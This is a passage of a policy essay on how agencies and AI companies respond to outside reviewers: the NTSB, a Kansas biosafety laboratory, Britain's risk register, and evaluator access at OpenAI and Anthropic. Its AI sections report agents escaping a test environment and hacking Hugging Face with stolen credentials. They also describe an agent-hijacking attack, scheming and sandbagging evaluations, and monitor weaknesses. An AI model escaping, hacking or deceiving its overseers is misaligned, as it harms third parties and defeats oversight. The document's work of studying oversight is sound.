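Changes over time are more informative because the duty to reply stays the same while other things vary. The Department of Transportation claimed in *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) that it had completed more of the board's recommendations in 2010 than in the last five years. The duty dates from 1975, so it can't explain the increase. LaHood credited his own emphasis on safety. Politicians have a motive to credit themselves, but a change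 of leadership is a plausible reason.

The January 2025 collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people, supports the same conclusion. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March and said the secretary acted on them immediately. It made 50 recommendations when it finished its investigation in January 2026, but six months later it complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the gaps in safety. The secretary had 90 days to reply in both cases, so the difference probably came from the public attention in the first weeks and the work each recommendation involved.

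A better test would compare recipients of similar advice after the same accident. In 2023 a gas explosion at a chocolate factory in Pennsylvania killed seven people, and the board sent recommendations to the federal pipeline regulator, all 50 states, several trade associations and the gas company. The law requires a reply only from the pipeline regulator's department. A researcher could compare recipients within each of hundreds of accidents, so that differences in how shocking the accidents were would not affect the result. Regulators and companies would still have different powers, so the most convincing test would be for Congress to phase in a duty to reply across agencies in random order.

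On present evidence, a duty to reply gives outsiders a date for a response and often a reason for the agency's decision. It may also prompt staff to consider advice they would otherwise have set aside, but there is little evidence that it changes many decisions.

### A foot-and-mouth laboratory in Kansas

Withholding money should be a stronger tool than requiring a letter, because the agency can't go ahead until it complies. Congress tried withholding money for a laboratory that the Department of Homeland Security wanted to build.

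In January 2009 the department chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility. The facility would replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, and its scientists would study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other hoofed animals. The United States had been free of the disease since 1929 and had not allowed research on the live virus on the mainland since 1937. About a tenth of the country's cattle lived within 200 miles of Manhattan.

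GAO criticised the department's methods for assessing the risk of doing this research on the mainland. According to the National Research Council, Congress then ordered the department to assess the risks at the Kansas site and required the Council to evaluate that assessment. The department couldn't commit construction money until the evaluation was complete.

The department's 2010 assessment put the chance that the virus would escape and start an outbreak at nearly 70 per cent over the laboratory's 50-year life, and the cost of an outbreak at between $9 billion and $50 billion. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* found "several major shortcomings" in this work. The panel thought that both the risk and the cost could well be significantly higher. It criticised the models of tornadoes, of the airborne spread of the virus, and of the epidemic that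 might follow. It agreed with the department that human error was the most likely cause of an escape, and that the virus would most likely leave on a contaminated object such as clothing.

In 2011 Congress attached a new condition to that year's construction money. The department had to complete half of the design planning and submit a revised risk assessment that addressed the panel's criticisms. The National Research Council would then have four months to evaluate the revision.

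### From 70 per cent to 0.11 per cent

The department's new assessment, delivered in February 2012, put the chance of an escape at about 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The earlier figure of 70 per cent works out at about 1 in 42 per year, roughly 1,100 times the new annual estimate. The old figure covered only the two most dangerous routes of escape, while the new one covered 142 possible events, including earthquakes and tornadoes.

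A second panel explained why the estimated risk had fallen in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*. The design was much further along, and its improvements may have accounted for some of the reduction. But the panel thought questionable assumptions had made the risk look artificially low. The department had assumed very low rates of human error, apparently without basing them on published research or experience. In at least one case, it expected workers in Kansas to make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories. It had also underestimated how much infectious material could escape.

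The department had also wrongly treated all failures as independent. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million uses. But if a power cut disables both once in 10,000 uses, they fail together about 100 times as often.

Such errors also multiply. If an escape requires four things to go wrong, and the assessors underestimate the probability of each tenfold, the final estimate is 10,000 times too low. The panel warned about this compounding and noted that the department had described its optimistic values as conservative.

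The department now considered natural disasters about 20 times more likely to release the virus than the laboratory's ordinary operations. Together with the total escape risk of 1 in 46,000 per year, this implies that ordinary work would cause an escape roughly once in a million years. The panel thought such tiny risks were inconsistent with experience of most complex industrial systems. It also thought the department had exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly by ignoring how strong the building would be. For earthquakes, the department had also used a measure of shaking that suits taller buildings, which may have inflated the hazard by a factor of 20.

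The National Research Council called the revision a substantial improvement that dealt with many of the first panel's criticisms. The department had adopted more conventional methods and explained them more clearly. But the Council still found the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks. The resulting estimate was not credible because its inputs were wrong or unsupported.

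### What withholding the money achieved

The government built the laboratory despite the panel's verdict. Congress had passed one law that made funding conditional on a completed evaluation and a later one that made it conditional on a revised assessment, but neither required the panel to approve what it reviewed. Construction of the main building began in 2015, and officials opened the $1.25 billion laboratory in May 2023, although its scientists needed further approvals before working with the most dangerous pathogens.

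The conditions did make the department produce a second assessment soon after a panel had criticised the first, whereas its bioterrorism assessment had faced no such requirement. By 2012 the department's designers had also strengthened the building against tornadoes, and the panel considered the design sound. The reviews may have encouraged this, but engineers would probably have strengthened a laboratory in Tornado Alley anyway. The risk assessment didn't take the stronger structure into account, which suggests that the assessors and the designers were not working closely together.

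Congress could have gone further and released the money only if the panel approved the assessment. That would have given the department a much stronger reason to get its estimates right. But it would also have let unelected experts block a laboratory that they themselves thought the country needed. The panel was not in a position to make that decision, because its charge was to judge the assessment, not the safety of the laboratory, and choosing the site was outside its expertise. A panel with a veto would probably also face much more pressure from both sides over its membership.

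A less drastic option would have been to require the department to correct the faults, or explain in public why it disagreed, before it spent the money. This would have combined the condition on money with a duty to reply, and Congress would have kept the final decision.

### Checking a second time

The Kansas case also shows that a repeat review can reveal problems that an agency's own progress report probably would not. The department could truthfully have reported that it had calculated the risk numerically, improved its model of epidemics and adopted standard methods. The second panel confirmed much of this progress but found that the risk estimate was still unreliable.

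An agency that expects a second review knows what the reviewers will look for. If it fixes the faults beforehand, the review has already worked, but it may fix only the faults that the first review criticized. The second panel in Kansas guarded against this by examining the new assumptions as well as the old criticisms. But in many places it couldn't verify the results, because the department had presented its data and methods poorly. A repeat review would be harder to prepare for if, after the agency had finished, the panel chose a sample of calculations and had someone redo them. The engineers who rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat without warning did something similar.

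Repeat reviews are also hard to time. A panel that returns within a year may find little more than plans. The EPA's reviewers partly found this in 2018, even after four years. A panel that waits a decade may find that the agency's leaders have changed and the programme is closing. In Kansas the second review came about a year and a half after the first, before construction of the laboratory had begun, when design changes were still fairly cheap. Reviewing a method just before a decision that depends on it is probably better than reviewing it at fixed intervals.

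The Kansas panel also met the department before the revision was finished. In September 2011 the panel held a workshop where outside experts discussed the department's plans, and in November the department briefed it on the design. Individual members could comment at open meetings, but the panel gave no collective advice until it had the final document. This gave the department useful early criticism without committing the panel to approve the result. A member who had suggested a method in September might still have found it harder to criticise that method the following spring.

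A study by the National Academies often costs around a million dollars, which is little compared with the price of the laboratory or the damage from an outbreak. For a small programme, though, a second study could cost more than the improvements are worth. The agency's staff must also spend time answering questions, and waiting for a review may make a project more expensive. A short check by two or three members of the original panel would be cheaper, but they might be too attached to their own advice to notice its faults.

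### Britain's national risk assessment

Britain has relied less on statutory duties. Its government keeps a confidential assessment of the main dangers to the country, from pandemics to power failures, and publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the assessment's method. The Academy recommended considering several scenarios for each risk, examining how one disaster can set off another, and paying more attention to how well prepared the country was. No law required the government to answer each recommendation or to carry out a plan.

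The government nevertheless changed its method. By the 2023 register, it was looking five years ahead instead of two for accidents and natural hazards, and consulting more outside experts. But the register still described each risk mainly through a single "reasonable worst-case scenario".

The Academy's work was only one of the reasons for these changes. A House of Lords committee made overlapping criticisms in December 2021, and by convention the government replies to parliamentary committees within about two months. The pandemic had also given officials an obvious reason to doubt their old method, which focused on influenza.

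In July 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. It asked for published replies within six months, and the government answered in January 2025. The inquiry reached much the same conclusion about scenarios as the Academy's review, which had begun about three years earlier, though it was not set up to check on the Academy's advice.

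## What outside evaluators may see and publish at AI companies

The board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants has a legal right to enter them and read their records. Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test an AI developer's models or examine its safety work, usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. Those terms changed quickly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into another company's servers. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee.

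### What each kind of access permits

OpenAI uses three forms of outside testing, each of which needs different access. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a model and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, evaluators examine how the developer tested the model without repeating the tests. In the third form, OpenAI asks specialists, such as biologists, to try a model and judge its answers.

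An evaluator who has only the public product can ask questions and read the answers, which is often called black-box access. This shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but it makes refusals hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses all 100 of an evaluator's requests to break into a practice network. The model may lack the skill, or its safety filters may be blocking it. If the evaluator then gets a version without filters and it completes 60 of the 100 tasks, the model has the skill and only the filters keep criminals from using it. An evaluator needs the unfiltered version to measure how dangerous the model is and the public version to measure how well the filters work.

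Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide that text from customers. An evaluator who can read it may find that it includes cheating as an option or identifies the task as a test. With access to a model's internals, evaluators can also study activity inside the network as it runs, or retrain a copy to see whether the original was performing below its ability. Training data can help explain the behaviour they find and suggest what else to check. For example, if the developer's scoring system rewarded answers that concealed a failed test, evaluators have good reason to look for concealment even in a model whose answers seem honest.

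Internal records matter most for rare events. Suppose an agent tries to get round its restrictions once in 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has a less than 10 per cent chance of seeing it. The developer's logs of 500,000 tasks would contain about 50 attempts, though somebody would have to know to look for them.

Employees often know what outside evaluators have missed. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued that interviews with staff help evaluators find their own blind spots, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Staff can also explain why the company dropped a test or ignored an alarm, which may not be in any log.

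Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they have. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its o3 model, as well as the final release candidates. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to fix what the testers find, but the model may change afterwards. A test of the final candidate is more relevant to customers, but it comes when the company is about to launch.

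Even with access, an evaluator may not reach a verdict. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research lists the models it has tested for deception and sabotage. It assessed a near-final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex but declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same day in February 2026. An evaluator being named in a developer's safety documents therefore doesn't mean that it endorsed the model.

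### Who approves the text

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators needed the company's approval to publish results of pre-release testing, and that it had the final say on its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany its models. Under such terms, the public may never see an evaluator's findings, even though the evaluator can write whatever it likes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got better terms for a report on the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but none had editorial control.

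The difference between approving evidence and approving conclusions is important, but a developer that controls only the evidence can still weaken a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a monitoring system misses a fifth of dangerous actions, and the proof is a set of internal logs. If the developer removes the logs from the report, the conclusion remains but looks unsupported. Readers may assume there was no proof unless the evaluator can tell them that the developer removed something.

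Evaluators have published unwelcome findings. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey of how people used the model. METR considered the survey poor evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had written the report for others to read, so suppressing criticism of its methodology would have been awkward. The review is weaker evidence about what a company would allow if an evaluator found something embarrassing in the company's private files.

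METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no payment for this kind of work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that depends on access still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which is a milder version of the problem with Gujarat's auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. But in at least one case, METR kept its access after criticising a developer. It published its criticism of Anthropic's report in May 2026, and that October Anthropic gave it deeper access than it gave any other evaluator.

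### Testing agreements with governments

Government institutes also test models with the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release and work with the companies to reduce risks. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

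OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of these tests. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's experts understand how the system fitted together before they attacked the released version. They found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. If the testers had run out of time after their first look, they would have reported the flaws as harmless.

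OpenAI calls both agreements voluntary. A government institute with a voluntary agreement has more expertise in national security than most private evaluators and doesn't need the developer's money, but it lacks GAO's right to demand records. Unless an audit law applies, a developer can decide how early to share a model, what to leave out, and whether to take part next time.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to OpenAI, the companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. Each company still has to negotiate with its assessors about what they may see.

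### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal, identifies the third person as an employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group, who was working for METR on contract.

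According to METR's report of 26 August, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through almost 4,000 a day. Instead they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

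Mother Jones concluded that the study was not exactly complete. Still, the investigators established how large the incident was, which outsiders could not have done from Hugging Face's side alone. Their positive findings are fairly reliable, since a message in which an agent plans an attack is good evidence however little time they had to look. The short visit matters more for what they didn't find, because three people who had to rely on unreliable assistants could easily have missed a second kind of misconduct.

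OpenAI ran another trial of deep access that summer, with much stricter rules on publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the building.

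OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. As a first step, he promised to let outside evaluators such as METR verify that Anthropic followed its safety commitments and assess its models' alignment, meaning how well they behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

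The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had become more flexible by mid-October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. It announced its terms on 15 October.

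Six METR employees now have desks and hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic fears that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share design details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it.

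Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction was excessive as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR has also promised to describe the limits on its access in its report.

These terms come close to what Amodei promised, but for now only METR has them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. It also plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would see less than METR does but could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could dispute publicly. Its work with a third partner, Faculty,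 the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR, and nothing in the reported terms would stop the company from ending the arrangement.

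### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with its own evaluators. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI first said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and warned that the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking openly.

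Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking any intellectual property. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a claim in the letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

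OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

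Outsiders cannot check either account because OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is weak evidence, since most of those people knew no more than the public did. The two accounts could also both be partly true. An employee could break a rule on confidential information while doing the outside work he was hired for, especially if the rules were unclear. A company could also enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics.

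Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which questions to ask. Whoever is right, an employee who saw the main contact for METR lose his job, apparently over how he talked to METR, has a strong reason to say less.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would be embedded assessors, meaning evaluators who work temporarily inside a developer with access to internal material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols, including ones for staff interviews, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

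The table compares these agreements with the one at Anthropic. All four allow OpenAI to redact confidential information before publication.

| Agreement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff | No veto, narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports |
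| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run | Findings after redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, approved researchers | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

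Apollo's terms, which Thezvi quotes at length, are the most detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, including the questions it couldn't assess. If all six work full time, Apollo will have nearly thirty times as many working days at OpenAI as the three investigators had on site after the Hugging Face breach.

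OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. These terms are much better than those of the summer's monitoring trial, in which the evaluators could not disclose redactions.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

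Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm from the monitoring system. If the alarm is in the logs, Apollo can publish the finding. Otherwise, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI won't, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably protects the company from rumours, but it works worst when the failure was an unrecorded decision.

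METR's assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

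Transluce has six weeks for its assessment, and both sides intend a second one of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should have broader access and cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that the developer reportedly wanted to buy is an unusual choice of assessor.

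Critics agreed that these terms fell short of employee-like access. None of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits the published descriptions, in which OpenAI promised researchers "who can provide context" to Apollo and Transluce. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

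Some of these critics have interests of their own. Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But readers can check their main point against the agreements' terms. An ordinary employee isn't limited to a list of approved colleagues and can use the company's messaging system. The four agreements also don't include verifying that the company follows its own safety commitments, the task Amodei put first.

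OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House accord. As thezvi points out, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. By late November the company had neither met the pledge nor openly abandoned it.

### Developers' reasons for limits

Outside testing can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use versions with lowered safeguards, so an evaluator with poor controls can cause the harm it is trying to measure. This risk is a strong reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, but a much weaker reason to limit which employees they may talk to, because talking to employees can't release an agent onto the internet.

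Trade secrets are a harder problem. A source told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a training method could be worth billions to a competitor and also be the reason a model learned to deceive. Only a few organisations can do these evaluations, so the same evaluators tend to examine rival developers.

Evaluators have set up internal barriers to protect developers' confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to a level that only a small group inside METR may see. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see what the six embedded staff see. These barriers make a leak less likely, but staff remember what they have learned, so a developer still has some reason to withhold its most valuable methods.

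Access also takes up staff time, because someone has to prepare the computers, find the records, answer questions and check drafts for secrets. Much of this falls to the safety researchers whose work the evaluators are examining. OpenAI said in October that people across the company had been working hard to get the partnerships running. This burden is a fair reason to start with a few evaluators, but pre-approving interviews adds to it, because someone has to keep the list and handle exceptions.

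OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards makes it harder to agree on terms, and different evaluators may need different things. But Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. METR had also published a proposal by then that called for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

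### Refusal, delay and narrow scope

A developer can resist outside review in several ways that look different to the public. The most obvious is to refuse access or information. OpenAI keeps assessors out of Slack, and Anthropic withholds the design of its models. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. Refusal is least harmful when evaluators can report it, because readers then know what the conclusions leave out. METR has the right to report refusals at Anthropic, and Apollo has the same right at OpenAI.

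Delay is harder to judge. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR 33 days after the September pledges, and OpenAI announced its four agreements after 65 days. OpenAI could easily have needed the extra month because it was negotiating with four partners instead of one. But Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access, and that nobody could tell him why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

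A developer can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers normally allow this, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to defend for a finding about the company's conduct, which no attacker could use. If it lasts until after a model's release, customers and governments learn of the problem when the release decision has already been made.

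Narrow scope is the hardest form of resistance to recognise. A developer can give an evaluator every record of one training run, accept every conclusion and redact nothing, and the public will still learn nothing about the other runs. The assigned question also limited what reviewers of government agencies could conclude. The panel that reviewed OMB's bulletin could recommend withdrawing it only because the question it was given allowed that answer.

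A narrow scope can also be sensible. METR may well find more by studying one important training run thoroughly than by sampling dozens, and a first project can reasonably be limited. But METR had proposed something broader, and OpenAI disclosed the difference in a footnote. When an evaluator publishes its proposal beforehand, as METR did in October, outsiders can compare what it asked for with what the developer allowed. Otherwise they can't tell whether the evaluator or the developer chose to leave something out.

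## What AI companies do with evaluators' recommendations

A developer that gives evaluators access can still ignore their advice. Outsiders need to see both the recommendations and the developer's response to judge how often that happens, and companies seldom publish both. The fullest public example of both is METR's 2025 review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which it was about to release for anyone to download.

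### Testing a model before an irreversible release

OpenAI can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can do neither after people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company's staff imitated such an attacker before the release. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, a danger level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

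OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a methodology review over an independent test because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to repeat this kind of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, considers methodology reviews most valuable early on, when a test's design can still change. It also warns that they can't catch mistakes that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

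The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to METR, OpenAI shared an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model it had already retrained in the same way. The reviewers then questioned the researchers for an hour. The review came early enough for OpenAI to take their advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

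### Only advice that fits into 14 working days

OpenAI wrote the guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. A recommendation had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and it had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards.

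METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and did not assess the model's abilities as a whole. Its assignment also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the retrained model, which others could then misuse.

The deadline of just under three weeks, though understandable for a company preparing a launch, ruled out studies that would take months, such as recruiting a few hundred volunteers to test whether the model helps beginners with laboratory work. It also affects the implementation rate, because advice that OpenAI couldn't follow quickly was never counted. GAO also tries to make feasible recommendations, but it decides for itself what is feasible.

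### Two counts of the same advice

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight.

| Subject of the recommendation | Urgent, carried out | Other, carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
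| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

OpenAI implemented 47 per cent of the recommendations according to METR's table, and 53 per cent according to the figure METR attributes to OpenAI. The two counts differ by one recommendation, probably the request for clear danger thresholds, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly met.

OpenAI carried out 83 per cent of the urgent recommendations and 27 per cent of the rest. That is a sensible way to use 14 days, but the urgent items weren't all difficult. Three of the five it completed mainly involved explaining or reporting something better, such as how often the model refused to answer. The other two changed the experiment. OpenAI added training data in which another model had deliberately put errors into biology protocols, and it reran all the models on a corrected version of an important test.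 It carried out two of the six recommendations for additional tests, the lowest rate for any sizeable group.

METR was also fairly generous in judging whether its requests had been met. It had asked for graphs showing how scores in biology and cybersecurity improve when a model gets more computing time to answer. METR found such a graph for one test and counted the item as done. GAO gives no credit for partial work, so it might have left the item open.

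OpenAI published only combined figures for the three reviewers. It acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five, yet they would have to account for six of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI's figures also imply that it acted on only two non-urgent recommendations, whereas METR reports that OpenAI acted on three from METR alone. Overlapping advice could explain both discrepancies. If METR and SecureBio made the same suggestion and only SecureBio called it urgent, OpenAI might have counted it once, as urgent. A published list showing which reviewers made each recommendation would have resolved this.

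### The request for clear thresholds

METR's most important unmet request was for OpenAI to publish and justify clear criteria for classing a model as High. METR also asked why the criteria should include ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. A model's performance on this one test might therefore decide whether OpenAI classed it as High.

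The result depends on which experts a model has to beat. On ProtocolQA, the median scientist scored 42 per cent and the experts' consensus baseline was 54 per cent. Every model in OpenAI's comparison fell below both, but a future model that scored 48 per cent would beat the median scientist and not the consensus. Scores had already fallen between two baselines on another biology test, where every model beat the 80th-percentile expert (63 per cent) and none beat the consensus (80 per cent). Without a published rule, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how such a score would affect the classification.

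OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. It also explained that ProtocolQA measured an ability to detect errors, which its other tests couldn't measure. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. METR reports that OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

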